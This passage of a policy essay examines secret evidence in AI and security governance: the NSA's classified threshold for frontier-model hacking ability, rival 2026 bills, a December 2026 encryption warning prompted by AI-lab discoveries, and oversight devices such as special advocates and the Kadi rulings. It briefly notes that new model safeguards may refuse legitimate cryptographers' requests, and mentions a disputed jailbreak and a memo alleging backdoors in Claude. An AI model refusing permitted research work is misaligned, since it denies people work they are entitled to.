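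### The threat, the test and the threshold

Officials can keep three things secret: what they know about the people who might misuse a model (the threat), the tasks they give the model (the test), and the result that leads to a review (the threshold). A government can hide one of these and publish another, for example by keeping the tasks secret and announcing the threshold.

There are good reasons to keep the test secret. Hickok (2026) criticizes the order in *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order* but accepts that a classified benchmark stops adversaries from working out which attacks the government can and can't detect. If developers had the tasks, a model could learn the answers during training, and its score would no longer measure its ability on unfamiliar systems. Publishing the tasks might also reveal security flaws that nobody has fixed yet.

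These reasons don't apply equally to the threshold. De Mooy points out that the US government has published technical limits in its export rules for decades, including encryption key lengths and chip performance limits. Companies could tell whether a rule applied to them while officials kept their assessment methods secret. For AI, De Mooy would publish the kinds of hacking ability that trigger a review, the standard of evidence, and how the NSA director reaches a decision.

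Publishing a limit helps companies design around it, as Nvidia did with its chips for China. But the largest developers can also design around a secret threshold if they learn it in private. Secrecy then mainly keeps outsiders from noticing, and leaves smaller companies unsure where the threshold is.

A model's hacking ability is also harder to measure than the length of a key. A seller can count the bits in a key before shipping a product, but a developer may not know what a model can do until it has finished training. Many proposals therefore use the amount of computing spent on training as a proxy. The European Union's AI Act sets a threshold of 10²⁵ operations, and some American proposals use 10²⁶. Companies can calculate this figure in advance, but it is a crude guide to danger. If DeepSeek's chips ran at 40 percent of their rated speed, the 2.788 million chip-hours it spent training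 V3 come to about 4 × 10²⁴ operations, less than half the European threshold. Later training can also give a model new abilities with relatively little computing. De Mooy would therefore use a public threshold only to decide which models to examine, and use tests, some of them classified, to judge how dangerous they are.

Secrecy about the threat is often justified, but the review depends less on threat intelligence than the June export order did. The NSA can test whether a model breaks into a network without knowing which foreign service would like to use it. Intelligence about adversaries matters more when officials decide how long to hold back a dangerous model.

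An opinion piece in Semafor offers a more modest explanation of the secrecy. It argues that nobody can yet certify a model as safe, so there is little to hide, and that the scheme's real use is to give the government a head start on new abilities. That would help it attack foreign computers as well as defend American ones, and governments naturally keep such work private. In August the NSA's deputy director said the agency wanted access to "all" models (DiMolfetta, 2026, *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says*). Even if the head start is worth having, it doesn't justify hiding the threshold from the companies and hospitals that depend on these models.

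### Assessors who don't depend on developers

If the NSA director both sets the threshold and applies it, nobody outside the agency can catch a mistake. The Federation of American Scientists proposes giving part of the work to federally funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory and Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute. These centres work for the government under long-term agreements that restrict outside work, so they don't need money from the developers whose models they would assess. They also already have the secure buildings and technical staff. The Defense Department would choose the assessors, and federal officials with security clearances would still make the final decision.

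The civilian standards agency, NIST, would publish criteria for trusted partners. De Mooy counted roughly 100 organisations with early access to restricted models in August and found no published rules for choosing them. Early access helps an organisation repair its software before attackers get the same model, so a small hospital or bank that is left out is more exposed to attack.

The proposal would keep the benchmark classified but let more people check it for errors. It would protect less well against bad faith, because the centres depend on the Defense Department for contracts. That department includes the NSA and was fighting Anthropic in court over the supply-chain label. An assessor might hesitate to tell its main customer that a rival's model was just as dangerous as Anthropic's. The Federation also accepts that another layer of assessment would take time and money.

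### Who would have to prove what

The Atlantic Council wants Congress to set the process in law because a president can easily undo a predecessor's executive order. The 2026 proposals differ most in who would bear the burden of proof.

| Scheme | Who must show what | To whom | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14409 | No one has to prove danger or safety; a model's test results decide whether it is covered | The NSA director | Up to 30 days before release to trusted partners |
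| FRONTIER Act (July) | The largest developers show that their safety practices are adequate | Licensed independent verifiers | At regular assessments, with critical incidents reported within 72 hours |
| Anthropic's draft bill (October) | The government shows an imminent catastrophic risk | A court | Before it can block a model |
| Amodei's outline (November) | Developers assess their risks and submit to tests | Government agencies or licensed testers | Before release, and for some training and internal use |

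Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced the FRONTIER Act on July 23 with four cosponsors from both parties. *Congress moves at tech pace* describes it as the core of a 269-page draft, the Great American AI Act. Under that draft, according to LawAI, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation would leave NIST, receive $100 million a year and oversee private verifiers. *The FRONTIER Act* (2026) would have these verifiers judge a developer's risk management framework, governance and monitoring. They could do this without intelligence about adversaries, so the bill avoids much of the problem of secret evidence. But for the same reason, their reports would not help much with an urgent warning that a particular foreign group was about to misuse a model.

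On October 16, Politico published the confidential bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* reported that, under the bill, the government could block a model only by showing a court an imminent catastrophic risk, and that safety advocates considered it weaker than the main bill already in Congress. Imminence is a demanding test that neither the smallpox threat of 2002 nor the airliner plot of 2006 would clearly have met. A dangerous model could do damage within hours of its release, yet the government might be unable to name anyone about to misuse it.

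Unlike the executive order, a court hearing would give a developer an independent judge. The hearing's value would depend heavily on whether the developer could read and answer the government's evidence, as Anthropic did with the Pentagon's memo about backdoors.

Amodei's November 30 outline, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), would give the government more power. It has five principles: risk assessments, testing and audits, evaluators who work inside companies with access like employees', a waiting period before a new model helps build its successor, and a link between the pace of development and progress on safety. InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026) reports that the government could block training or use if a model's abilities passed certain limits and its safeguards had not improved to match. The waiting period would be 60 to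 90 days. Anthropic plans to try 14 days voluntarily, and it has delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks.

None of the five principles deals with classified evidence. A developer can examine and repeat tests of its model unless officials classify them. But if Congress simply made the NSA's benchmark compulsory, a company could lose the right to release a product because of a test it had never seen. Such a law would need to say what a developer may read and who can check the rest.

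Who has the burden of proof matters most when tests are inconclusive. Suppose 2 of the next 40 frontier models are dangerous, and tests are inconclusive for one of them and for 19 of the 38 harmless ones. If the government has to prove danger, it must allow all 20 unclear models, including the dangerous one. If developers have to prove safety instead, the government holds back all 20, including the 19 harmless ones. If holding back each model costs $1 billion, the stricter rule is worth it only if it prevents more than $20 billion of damage. Secret evidence makes safety harder to prove, because developers can't resolve doubts that officials won't describe.

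Other bills are either narrower or much stricter. De Mooy notes that the AI Incident Reporting Act would require the Commerce Department to tell congressional leaders and the relevant committees about serious incidents. Zvi Mowshowitz's *The Once And Future Fable #5* reports that the act defines the models it covers by what they can do, which is harder to write into law than a computing limit but closer to the danger. Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders propose a permanent ban on AI that is too powerful for humans to control. Such a ban wouldn't depend on intelligence about a particular adversary, though someone would still have to decide which systems it covered.

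Stanton (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* that legislation was largely stalled at the end of November. Democrats will take control of both houses of Congress in January 2027 and could pass a bill, but Trump has dismissed calls for regulation and could veto it. Terry (2026) wrote in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* that Amodei's proposals had met a chilly reception outside Anthropic.

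### Too weak, or too useful to the large companies

Some critics think tests and audits would change little. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn It’s* (2026) reports safety experts' objection that Amodei's plan would not stop the most dangerous advances. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz supports much of the plan but doubts it would constrain a developer who wanted to get around it. The major developers already test their models before release, and a company could write a risk report that technically complied with the law but revealed nothing useful. Mowshowitz also thinks the evaluators inside companies have received less access than they were promised, partly because the companies want to protect trade secrets.

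Deadlines can weaken a scheme too. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) criticised another proposal that would make government evaluation mandatory but would not let the evaluator block a release. If the evaluator missed the deadline, the developer could release the model. An understaffed agency would then have little influence. But without a deadline, an agency could block a model by never finishing its evaluation, so De Mooy's default of release seems right as long as Congress pays for enough testers. The Institute counts roughly five leading developers, few enough for the government to assess them itself instead of waiting for a private assessment industry to develop.

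Opponents of regulation worry about capture, in which regulated companies shape the rules to suit themselves. The Blaze's *America doesn’t need Dario Amodei’s permission to build* (2026) argues that large companies can absorb the cost of compliance and influence the standards more easily than new competitors can. It also points to Amodei's record at OpenAI, which withheld the full version of GPT-2 in 2019, when he was research director, for fear of fake news and spam. That model looks primitive today. The example is a fair reason to ask for evidence with each new warning, but the false alarm did little harm because OpenAI released the full model later that year.

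Anthropic's June proposal partly addresses the complaint about competitors. According to Quartz (2026), it would apply only to models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations by developers that earned more than $500 million from AI or spent more than $1 billion on AI research and development. Most start-ups would be exempt. The large companies could still influence the tests, since they employ many of the people who know how to write them.

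Capture is at least as great a danger under the secret framework. Three of the largest developers commented on the draft, while smaller rivals and the public could not read it. If one of the three had persuaded officials to set the threshold just above its own model, outsiders could not tell.

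## The December 2026 warning about weaknesses in encryption

On December 2, 2026, the NSA, whose director sets the secret threshold for frontier models, publicly urged everyone who owns, runs or supplies a national security system to "immediately accelerate" the move to post-quantum cryptography (NSA, 2026). It issued the warning after AI companies privately told the government about weaknesses in some of the encryption now in use. Freedom Bunker's *Adversaries Are Already Collecting* (2026), which reprints long extracts from the warning, notes that the agency named no company, algorithm or finding.

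Much of the internet depends on public-key methods such as RSA and elliptic curves. Computers use them to agree on secret keys and to check who signed a software update. Each relies on a mathematical problem that people believed was too hard to solve. A large enough quantum computer could solve these problems, but none was known to exist when the White House budget director wrote to federal agencies in June (Vought, 2026, in *Execution of the Migration to Post-Quantum Cryptography*). Post-quantum cryptography relies on different problems, which cryptographers believe neither ordinary nor quantum computers can solve.

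### A "significant threat" that was not "immediate and widespread"

The NSA called the discoveries, together with quantum computing, a "significant threat". On the same day, it signed a calmer statement with the Office of the National Cyber Director and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA). According to CBS News' *NSA urges agencies to strengthen defenses*, the three agencies judged that recent AI advances "do not present an immediate and widespread threat" to the encryption in question.

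These statements are mostly compatible. An attack that needed months of work on a very large computer would worry the operator of a military network but hardly matter to somebody buying shoes online. Read literally, the more reassuring statement also rules out only a threat that is both immediate and widespread, so there could still be an immediate threat to a few valuable targets.

Later statements partly filled this gap. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) agreed with the American assessment, and its chief technology officer, Ollie Whitehouse, told the Financial Times that the discovery posed no immediate threat. On December 5 OpenAI and Anthropic revealed that their researchers had separately found the weaknesses while testing unreleased models. They wrote that the findings "aren't an immediate threat to the public", an assurance that does not clearly extend to embassies and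 armies.

### The lattice papers were a different matter

On November 30, two days before the warning, Anthropic published four papers on lattice cryptography, which relies on the difficulty of finding certain points in a grid with hundreds of dimensions. Two of the new post-quantum standards, ML-KEM and ML-DSA, are based on lattice cryptography. An unreleased Claude model had found a quantum algorithm that in theory solves some of the underlying problems faster than earlier methods, but only for keys far larger than anyone uses.

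Outsiders could check this warning. The Cryptography Incident Review Group, a panel of specialists, found that the attack "requires vastly more computation than the best previously known attacks" and recommended continuing the move to post-quantum methods. Free Press Journal's *AI Fear* quotes panel member Christopher Peikert as saying that Anthropic had found no improved attack on the adopted standards and that some less structured lattice designs now looked more secure. Another member, Daniele Micciancio, pointed out that companies would still depend on older methods such as RSA if they stopped migrating, and that a quantum computer could break those methods with far fewer resources.

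No panel could do the same for the discoveries behind the NSA's warning. Whitehouse said the discoveries concerned other algorithms already in use and were "not in the same ballpark" as the published research (Martin, 2026, in *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research*). OpenAI and Anthropic confirmed that the weaknesses were unrelated to the lattice papers and did not affect the new standards.

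The papers do give a reason for caution about the replacement, since Anthropic said it was somewhat less confident in the mathematics over the long run. A hybrid system partly addresses this by combining an old method with a new one, so that an attacker has to break both. Vought's memo allows agencies to use hybrids but describes them as a complex and resource-intensive stopgap.

### What is binding, and on whom

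The NSA worded its December notice as advice. The binding deadlines come from earlier policies, and reports often confuse them.

| Who | What they must do | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Buyers of new national security systems | Use quantum-resistant algorithms that the NSA has approved | From January 1, 2027 |
| Operators of existing national security systems | Make them quantum-resistant | 2035 |
| Other federal agencies, for their most important systems | Use post-quantum methods to agree on keys, then for digital signatures | End of 2030 for keys, end of 2031 for signatures |
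| The same agencies, for their remaining systems | Complete the migration | 2035 |
| Federal contractors | Nothing yet, because officials have still to make the rule | End of 2030, if the rule takes effect as planned |
| Everyone else | Nothing | None |

National security systems handle intelligence, military command and weapons, or hold classified information, as MeriTalk's *NSA Urges Immediate Post-Quantum Acceleration for National Security Systems* explains. Their deadlines come from the policy CNSSP 15 and related directives, according to Mondaq's *Migrating from Traditional Algorithms to Post-Quantum Cryptography*.

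The deadlines for other agencies come from Executive Order 14412, which President Trump signed on June 22, 2026. The order, *Securing the Nation Against Advanced Cryptographic Attacks* (White House, 2026), sets the 2030 and 2031 deadlines only for "high value assets" and for systems whose failure would have a high impact, and it excludes national security systems. Vought's memo keeps 2035 for the rest. Free Press Journal described the change more broadly, reporting that Trump had moved the deadline for completing the federal transition from 2035 to 2030. The White House website numbers the order 14409, which is the number of the order on testing frontier models.

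Trump also told officials to propose a rule for contractors within 180 days, or by December 19. Owners of critical infrastructure, such as power companies, get help with their plans but no deadline. So the government has mainly set requirements for itself and its suppliers. Britain's targets are similar. Its highest-priority services are due to switch by 2031 and everything else by 2035, according to CNA's *Britain says AI advances pose encryption threat but risk not immediate*.

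### Collecting now to read later

The NSA supported the word "immediately" by claiming that adversaries "are already collecting encrypted information to decrypt once the capabilities become available". A spy service can copy traffic from a cable without being able to read it. The copy includes the messages in which two computers agreed on their key. If the service later learns how to solve the mathematical problem that protected this exchange, it can recover the key and read the whole conversation.

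Suppose a ministry's messages have to stay secret for 15 years, and a foreign intelligence service will be able to read its copies of them from the start of 2034. If the ministry finishes switching to new encryption at the end of 2031, the service will be able to read 13 years of messages that are still sensitive, from 2019 to 2031. Finishing at the end of 2028 would reduce that to 10 years, but no upgrade can protect messages the service has already copied.

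The ministry would see no damage before 2034 and perhaps none afterwards, because an intelligence service that can read another country's secrets has good reason to hide that ability. Requiring observed harm before acting is therefore a particularly bad test here, since by the time anyone could document the harm, the ministry could no longer prevent it.

This probably also explains why agencies must replace their key agreement before their signatures. A forged signature is useful only while computers still accept it, so agencies can wait until just before somebody breaks a signature method to replace it, but they have to change key agreement years earlier. Signatures are difficult to replace in practice because some are built into hardware that nobody can update.

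The argument is weaker for information that soon goes out of date. A company whose secrets matter for only a week has little to fear from someone reading them in 2034. The NCSC sensibly advised most users to take "a measured approach".

The evidence that adversaries are collecting encrypted data to decrypt later is secret. In August 2023 officials warned that attackers "could target" sensitive information for this purpose (NSA's *Post-Quantum Cryptography*, 2023), and the June 2026 order still described a "risk" of it. By December the NSA was stating it as a fact, without explaining publicly what had changed. The claim is still plausible, because storage is cheap and CBS News notes that intelligence agencies in the United States and elsewhere collect data they can't yet read. But readers can't tell whether the NSA used firmer wording because it had new intelligence or because it wanted people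 to act faster.

### Why the claim met little resistance

Eight companies, including competitors, backed the government on the day of the warning: Amazon, Anthropic, Apple, Cloudflare, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Oracle. WPXI's *Tech companies back US call to upgrade encryption systems* quotes Matthew Prince, chief executive of the internet infrastructure company Cloudflare: "Yes, we were briefed on something. Yes, it's a big deal." In June, by contrast, Anthropic disputed the government's account of the Fable jailbreak, and outside security experts sided with Anthropic.

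The eight signatures don't amount to eight independent confirmations, because two of the companies made the discoveries and the others may all have heard the same briefing. Their joint statement supports the guidance but doesn't claim that anyone had checked the mathematics. It is also unclear whether OpenAI and Anthropic found the same weakness. If they did, each result supports the other; otherwise, each depends on one laboratory and whoever in government reviewed its work. Whitehouse called the discovery "new" and "valid", but he had learned of it from the Americans through classified channels and didn't explain how Britain had tested it.

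The companies' changes to their own systems are better evidence than their signatures, because companies don't usually rebuild working systems just to support a press release. OpenAI and Anthropic are moving up their own migrations from several years away to the first half of 2027. Google and the browser maker Mozilla announced on December 3 that they would move away from P-256, a common elliptic curve, according to Mowshowitz's timeline in *AI Makes Breakthroughs in Cryptography*.

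The warning was also easier to believe because it made a kind of claim that can be tested. Any competent cryptographer who is allowed to see an attack on an encryption method can find out whether it works, whereas nobody could test the reports about Iraq's mobile laboratories in this way. The NSA's own interests make the warning more believable too. The agency reads foreign communications, and in the 1990s it wanted to keep strong encryption from foreigners, but those who follow its public advice now will be harder to spy on.

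The government was already planning to switch to quantum-resistant encryption before the warning. NSA (2022) announced the new algorithm requirements four years earlier, and the warning came 30 days before the rule for new purchases took effect (Otto, 2026, in *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption*). Quantum computers are a sufficient reason to switch, so the secret discoveries are needed only to justify switching faster.

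This greatly lowers the threshold for acting. Suppose an agency has to spend $100 million on the switch sooner or later, and finishing three years early would add $10 million but prevent half of a $500 million loss if the secret weakness is real. The early finish is worth its cost if the probability that the weakness is real is above 10 / (0.5 × 500), or 4 percent, which makes speeding up close to a low-regret measure. If the NSA's secret claim were the only reason to switch, the full $110 million would count and the threshold would be 44 percent, so switching would not be a low-regret measure.

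Finally, the measure doesn't stop anyone from publishing research or using a product. Only the companies have imposed restrictions of that kind. OpenAI and Anthropic are withholding their methods after consulting the government, and they are adding safeguards to stop their models from helping to develop attacks on widely used encryption. Those models may refuse more requests from cryptographers doing legitimate work.

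### Costs, vague wording and interested companies

According to a press release from the security company Qryptonic (2025), the US standards agency NIST says the earlier change from Triple DES encryption to AES took 23 years. NIST expects the new change to be much larger. ExecutiveGov reports that the Federal Aviation Administration is seeking help with air traffic control systems whose old equipment may not support the new methods. Other organisations will have to replace hardware. Hurrying also takes staff from other work, as the smallpox programme did in 2003. A hospital that moves its few security specialists to replacing encryption may leave ordinary flaws unrepaired.

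The vague wording made planning harder. The cryptographer Filippo Valsorda took the guidance to mean that 256-bit elliptic curves might be broken, while Prince told people to "assume anything that uses RSA" (Constantin, 2026, in *Prince*). RSA is a different method, and the Financial Times reportedly found that it was unaffected. Some readers also confused the warning with the lattice papers. Infosecurity Magazine's *NSA Calls for “Immediate” Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography* reported that the NSA had cited Anthropic's research, although a US official told the Wall Street Journal that the warning concerned a different discovery (Hindustan Times' *NSA Urges Immediate Cryptographic Upgrade, Citing AI and Quantum Advances*). National Law Review's *6 Steps Businesses Can Take to Heed Recent Federal Warning About Encryption* told companies that AI could get around "existing quantum cryptography".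 A manager who believed that might delay buying the protection the NSA was recommending.

The vagueness also hid little from experts. The NSA's advisory let operators who couldn't switch yet use the strongest methods on its 2015 list. Wang (2026), in *Did AI rediscover a cryptographic attack NSA had known since 2015?*, took this as a clue that the weakness lies in 256-bit curves, which the NSA had dropped in 2015. Foreign codebreakers can make the same inference. Once Google and Mozilla had announced their plans for P-256, naming the affected family of algorithms would probably have given attackers little help and everyone else a good deal.

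Wang also suspects that the NSA had known of the weakness since 2015 and kept quiet in order to exploit it. This is speculation, and it conflicts with Whitehouse's statement that the discovery is new. The agency may have dropped the shorter curves to leave a larger safety margin.

The companies that vouched for the warning have something to gain from it. Anthropic had recently sold shares to the public, and a discovery that alarms the NSA is good advertising for an unreleased model. Several of the other signatories sell cloud and security services to organisations that will now upgrade. These interests don't make the discovery false, but they are a reason to give more weight to endorsements from people who could lose by making them.

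The secret may not last in any case. ProtoThema's *No one is safe* (2026) summarises a Financial Times report that OpenAI and Anthropic were rated at or slightly below level three on a five-level security scale from the research organisation RAND. Companies at that level can resist ordinary hackers but remain vulnerable to the most capable states. The two companies also warned that "American labs are not the only research labs". If two of them found such weaknesses within months, a Chinese laboratory could do so too, without stealing anything. That is a good reason to move quickly rather than assume that secrecy will provide much time.

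### What later disclosure would settle

The most useful disclosure would be the attack itself, including the algorithms and key sizes it affects and the computing power it needs. If it breaks a common method at a price a government could pay, the NSA was right to hurry the operators of sensitive systems. If it works only on rare methods or, like the published lattice attack, only at unrealistic key sizes, the agency overstated the danger. If criminals could afford it, the calmer statement was mistaken, and the public should have heard more.

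OpenAI and Anthropic are withholding the exact dates of their discoveries, so outsiders can't tell how long the government waited before warning anyone. Records from 2015 could support or undermine Wang's theory.

Publishing the mathematics would not show whether adversaries are storing traffic. That would take a declassified report, a defector or a leak from a foreign service, and a few years without such evidence would not settle the question. The companies' progress in moving their own systems will provide an earlier sign of how serious the weaknesses are. OpenAI and Anthropic should have finished by the middle of 2027, and *OpenAI and Anthropic say cryptography flaws 'have always existed'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that their critical systems will be done sooner. If the companies miss the mid-2027 deadline and show little concern, outsiders will have reason to doubt that the weaknesses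 were as serious as the NSA suggested.

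## Ways to check secret evidence without publishing it

The NSA could have settled most doubts about its December encryption warning by publishing the attack, but anyone with enough computing power could then have used it. Governments face the same problem whenever evidence that would persuade the public would also help an adversary. Instead of publishing the evidence, they can let a few outsiders check it in secret, or limit how long officials may act before someone checks it.

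### The disclosure dilemma

In *The Disclosure Dilemma*, Carnegie and Carson (2019) studied governments that have secret evidence of another country breaking international rules. Suppose a government's spies find a hidden nuclear plant. Other countries would be more likely to help stop the project if they saw the evidence, but a photograph or an intercepted call may reveal how the spies got it. The offender could then move the plant or catch the informant, so the government may prefer to say nothing.

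Carnegie and Carson argue that an international organisation can ease this dilemma if it can keep secrets. The government shows its evidence to a few of the organisation's officials, who analyse it and can act on it without passing it on. For example, they might send inspectors and publish only what the inspectors find.

Carnegie and Carson's evidence comes from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites for signs of weapons work. They used data on intelligence disclosures and all known cases of nuclear proliferation, and found that governments shared more intelligence once the agency could protect it better, and that the number of undeclared nuclear facilities fell. The increase in sharing supports their argument more directly than the fall in undeclared facilities, because the agency's inspectors also gained stronger legal powers in the 1990s, which may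 also have contributed to the fall.

The IAEA has also exposed bad intelligence quickly. In early 2003 the United States gave it documents that seemed to show Iraq trying to buy uranium from Niger. The agency concluded that they were forgeries, and its director told the UN Security Council on March 7. The invasion of Iraq began less than two weeks later, so a quick and correct check doesn't help if the government has already decided what to do.

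Governments that supply intelligence gain influence because they choose which rivals to expose. Acton (2014), in *International Verification and Intelligence*, accepts that sharing intelligence is risky for both sides but considers it critical to verifying arms control agreements. The organisation that receives the intelligence may also become secretive. Hibbs (2012), in *Intel Inside*, wrote that specialists had spent a decade changing the IAEA's safeguards system without explaining the changes to the agency's member states.

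### Why secret oversight may not reassure citizens

*Democratic Secrecy* (Thompson, 1999) treats the problem as a conflict within democracy. Citizens can consent to a policy, or punish officials for it, only if they know what it is. But some policies that citizens would want work only in secret, and explaining them well enough for people to judge would make the policies fail. The Blog of the APA (2026) objects that people shut out of a decision also stop being co-authors of the policies they live under.

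Sagar argues in *On Combating the Abuse of State Secrecy* that none of the obvious solutions is adequate. Citizens can't dismiss every claim that rests on hidden evidence, because they have accepted that the government has to keep some information secret. They can't rely on demanding whatever is harmless to publish, because the executive decides what is harmless. They can ask legislators or judges to read the secrets for them, but then they have to trust those people without seeing what they saw. Sagar concludes that democracies rely heavily on leaks, which troubles him because it makes oversight depend on the virtues of private individuals.

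Even honest overseers may not help much if they make the same mistakes as the agency. In the invented licence case, the sceptical company thought the threat had a 7 percent chance of being real after reading the agency's report, and the rule was justified only if that chance was above 10 percent. Suppose a cleared reviewer approves 90 percent of reports about real threats and 30 percent of false alarms. The reviewer's approval should raise the company's estimate to about 18 percent, which is enough to justify the rule. But if the reviewer trusts the same faulty sources as the agency and approves 80 percent of false alarms, the estimate should rise only to about 8 percent.

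Sagar may therefore be slightly too pessimistic. If outsiders know how often a reviewer rejects a case, they can learn something from the reviewer without reading the secrets. A government could publish the rejection rate without exposing a source, although officials might submit a few hopeless cases to make the reviewer look strict.

### Intelligence committees and expert panels

Legislative committees hear secret evidence in closed sessions, and some have exposed serious errors. The US Senate's intelligence committee found many of the faults in the Iraq estimate, but only after the invasion. Its members depend on the executive to tell them what to look at. Most of them learned from the press that President George W. Bush had authorised wiretaps without warrants. Sagar quotes one member, Senator Ron Wyden, responding that he knew little despite sitting on the committee.

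Party loyalty is another weakness. A member of a committee that handles secret evidence normally needs the committee's agreement to reveal a scandal, while a member of an ordinary committee can announce one alone. A majority from the president's party may protect the president, and a hostile majority may release secrets to embarrass the president. Giving the committee more access doesn't solve this, but letting a minority of members send a disputed claim to outside experts might help.

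A panel of experts suits technical questions better, and it can publicly disagree with the government, as the cleared panel on encryption did in 1996. But officials often choose who sits on the panel and what its members see. In 2012, the British government wanted to hold more civil court hearings in secret. It showed an independent reviewer its evidence that they were needed, but refused to show the same material to some of the security-cleared lawyers who worked in such hearings. A parliamentary committee said it was disappointed by the refusal and was still not persuaded that the government had proved its case.

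### Special advocates in Britain

Those lawyers are called special advocates. Parliament created the role in 1997 for immigration cases involving national security, and in 2013 it allowed closed hearings in civil cases generally.

1. The government asks a judge to allow secret evidence that the other side may not see.
2. The excluded person usually chooses a special advocate from a list of cleared lawyers, and the government's law officers make the appointment.
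3. The advocate reads the secret evidence, and from then on generally needs permission to discuss the case with the excluded person.
4. In the closed hearing, the advocate argues that the government should disclose more and challenges whatever stays secret.
5. The judge may give a public judgment and a secret one.

Without this procedure, a judge who agreed that evidence was too sensitive to disclose had to leave it out of the case. That could prevent the government from defending itself or deprive the other side of documents that would have helped it.

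In the Ministry of Justice's *Independent report on the operation of closed material procedure* (2022), the retired judge Duncan Ouseley reviewed the first five years of the civil procedure. He found that without closed hearings, almost all the cases that used them could not have gone ahead, or would have been settled because the government could not present its defence. The best evidence that the hearings can also help the government's opponents is a case the Campaign Against Arms Trade brought over British arms exports to Saudi Arabia. Courts presume that officials have acted properly, and the campaign won on appeal because secret material rebutted that presumption.

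Ouseley also found that the hearings were slow and that disclosure alone could take several months. Judges can end a closed procedure if it is no longer justified, but none had ever done so. The courts kept a library of secret judgments that no judge, government lawyer or special advocate had used. In April 2024, twenty-five special advocates refused new appointments until the government fixed the system's defects. The UK Human Rights Blog's *Secret Justice* (2024) describes them as most of the special advocates practising in England, Wales and Northern Ireland. The government then promised to act on 16 of Ouseley's 20 recommendations, though the Law Gazette reported that critics doubted some of the promises.

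An incident in January 2026 raised doubts about the advocates' independence. *Al-Libi v Home Office & others* (Chamberlain, 2026) describes what happened to Rachel Toney, an advocate acting for a Guantánamo detainee who accuses British intelligence of complicity in his torture. She had kept secret files from a similar case and used them to win a ruling on disclosure. On January 20, government staff, including a member of the opposing legal team, opened the safe in her office while she was away. They took her files and notes and deleted a folder from her secure laptop. Lawyers at MI5 and MI6, Britain's domestic and foreign intelligence services, had discussed reporting her to her vetting officer or professional regulator.

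Chamberlain found five serious failings and no basis for suggesting that Toney had acted improperly. He also accepted that the agencies had security reasons for wanting the files back, that the staff had not entered unlawfully, and that nobody on the other side had read her notes. The government apologised and returned everything in February. But an advocate who needs a security clearance to work may hesitate to annoy the agencies if their lawyers respond to effective advocacy by questioning that clearance.

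Special advocates also can't easily check technical claims. If the Defense Department's memo about backdoors in Claude had been secret, an advocate might not have known it was wrong and could not have freely asked Anthropic's engineers. A case like that would need a cleared engineer as well as a cleared lawyer.

### Summaries and the Kadi rulings

An unclassified summary gives the affected person the substance of an accusation without revealing the source. Thompson and the political theorist Amy Gutmann propose a related rule that a government may hide the details of a policy but must disclose the policy itself and the fact that the details are secret. Sagar replies that officials can make the public part so general that it is useless.

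Officials may also exaggerate the harm of publishing a summary. William Colby, a former CIA director, told Congress that publishing even a single figure for the intelligence budget would soon lead to a description of the agencies' activities. The US government has published the total regularly since 2007 and still keeps most of the details secret. A summary can also mislead, as the British dossier on Iraq did when it left out the analysts' doubts.

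The European Union's highest court set minimum standards for summaries in two rulings on Yassin Kadi, a Saudi businessman. In October 2001, at the request of the United States, a UN committee put him on a list of people linked to al-Qaeda, and the EU froze his assets. Diritti Comparati's *Kadi II, or the happy ending of K's trial* recounts that in 2008 the court struck down the EU measure against him because nobody had told him the reasons. The judges left the measure in force for three months so that the EU could correct the mistake. The UN committee then released a summary, and the EU kept Kadi on its list.

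In 2013 the court ruled for Kadi again, holding that officials must disclose at least the summary, let the person reply and consider the reply impartially. If the person sues, officials must prove that at least one sufficient reason is well founded, and the person doesn't have to prove innocence. Secrecy doesn't entitle officials to withhold evidence from the judges, though the judges may agree to keep it from the person. If officials withhold it anyway, the judges must decide the case on what the person has been allowed to see.

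The court found one of the five accusations too vague, because it concerned unnamed companies in Albania and gave no dates. The other four were specific enough for Kadi to answer, but the EU had no evidence to support them. EU officials had seen only the UN's summary. The court also held that Kadi's hiring of a suspected extremist in 1992 might have justified listing him in 2002 but was too old to justify keeping him on the list in 2008.

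Under the Kadi standards, Commerce Secretary Lutnick's June 2026 letter to Anthropic would probably have been too vague, because it gave no facts that the company could answer. But the standards don't guarantee a quick remedy. The final judgment came almost twelve years after Kadi was listed, and the UN had already removed him from its own list in 2012.

### Allied agencies with their own sources

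A government can also ask an ally to check a warning without showing the evidence to the public. The ally's view is most useful if the ally has its own sources and is free to disagree. In 2017 Britain and Australia responded differently from the United States to the reported threat from laptop bombs, and the difference gave outsiders some evidence of how strong the case for the American ban was.

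Agreement between allies can be misleading when they rely on the same source. British and American agencies both believed that Iraq had mobile biological laboratories, but both relied on Curveball, an informant for German intelligence. Britain's endorsement of the December 2026 encryption warning had a similar weakness, because British officials had learned of the discovery from the Americans. An ally should therefore say whether it has separate evidence, even if it can't reveal what that evidence is. If the claim is about an AI model, the ally can repeat the test on the model without needing an intelligence source.

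### Provisional controls under world trade law

The remedies so far depend on somebody reading the secret evidence. A time limit helps even when nobody outside the government can read it. Trade law has a well-developed version for health rules. Countries in the World Trade Organization (WTO) normally need sufficient scientific evidence for measures that protect people, animals or plants from disease and pests. Article 5.7 of the agreement on such measures makes an exception if a country meets four conditions:

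1. the scientific evidence is insufficient;
2. the country bases its measure on the relevant information available;
3. it seeks the further information it needs for a more objective assessment of the risk;
4. it reviews the measure within a reasonable time.

The WTO's Appellate Body applied these conditions to Japan in 1999. Japan was worried about a moth that attacks fruit, and required exporters to show that their treatment killed the moth on each variety of a fruit separately, so successful tests on one kind of apple did not count for another. The United States objected, and the Appellate Body agreed that there was too little evidence to require this for apples, cherries, nectarines and walnuts.

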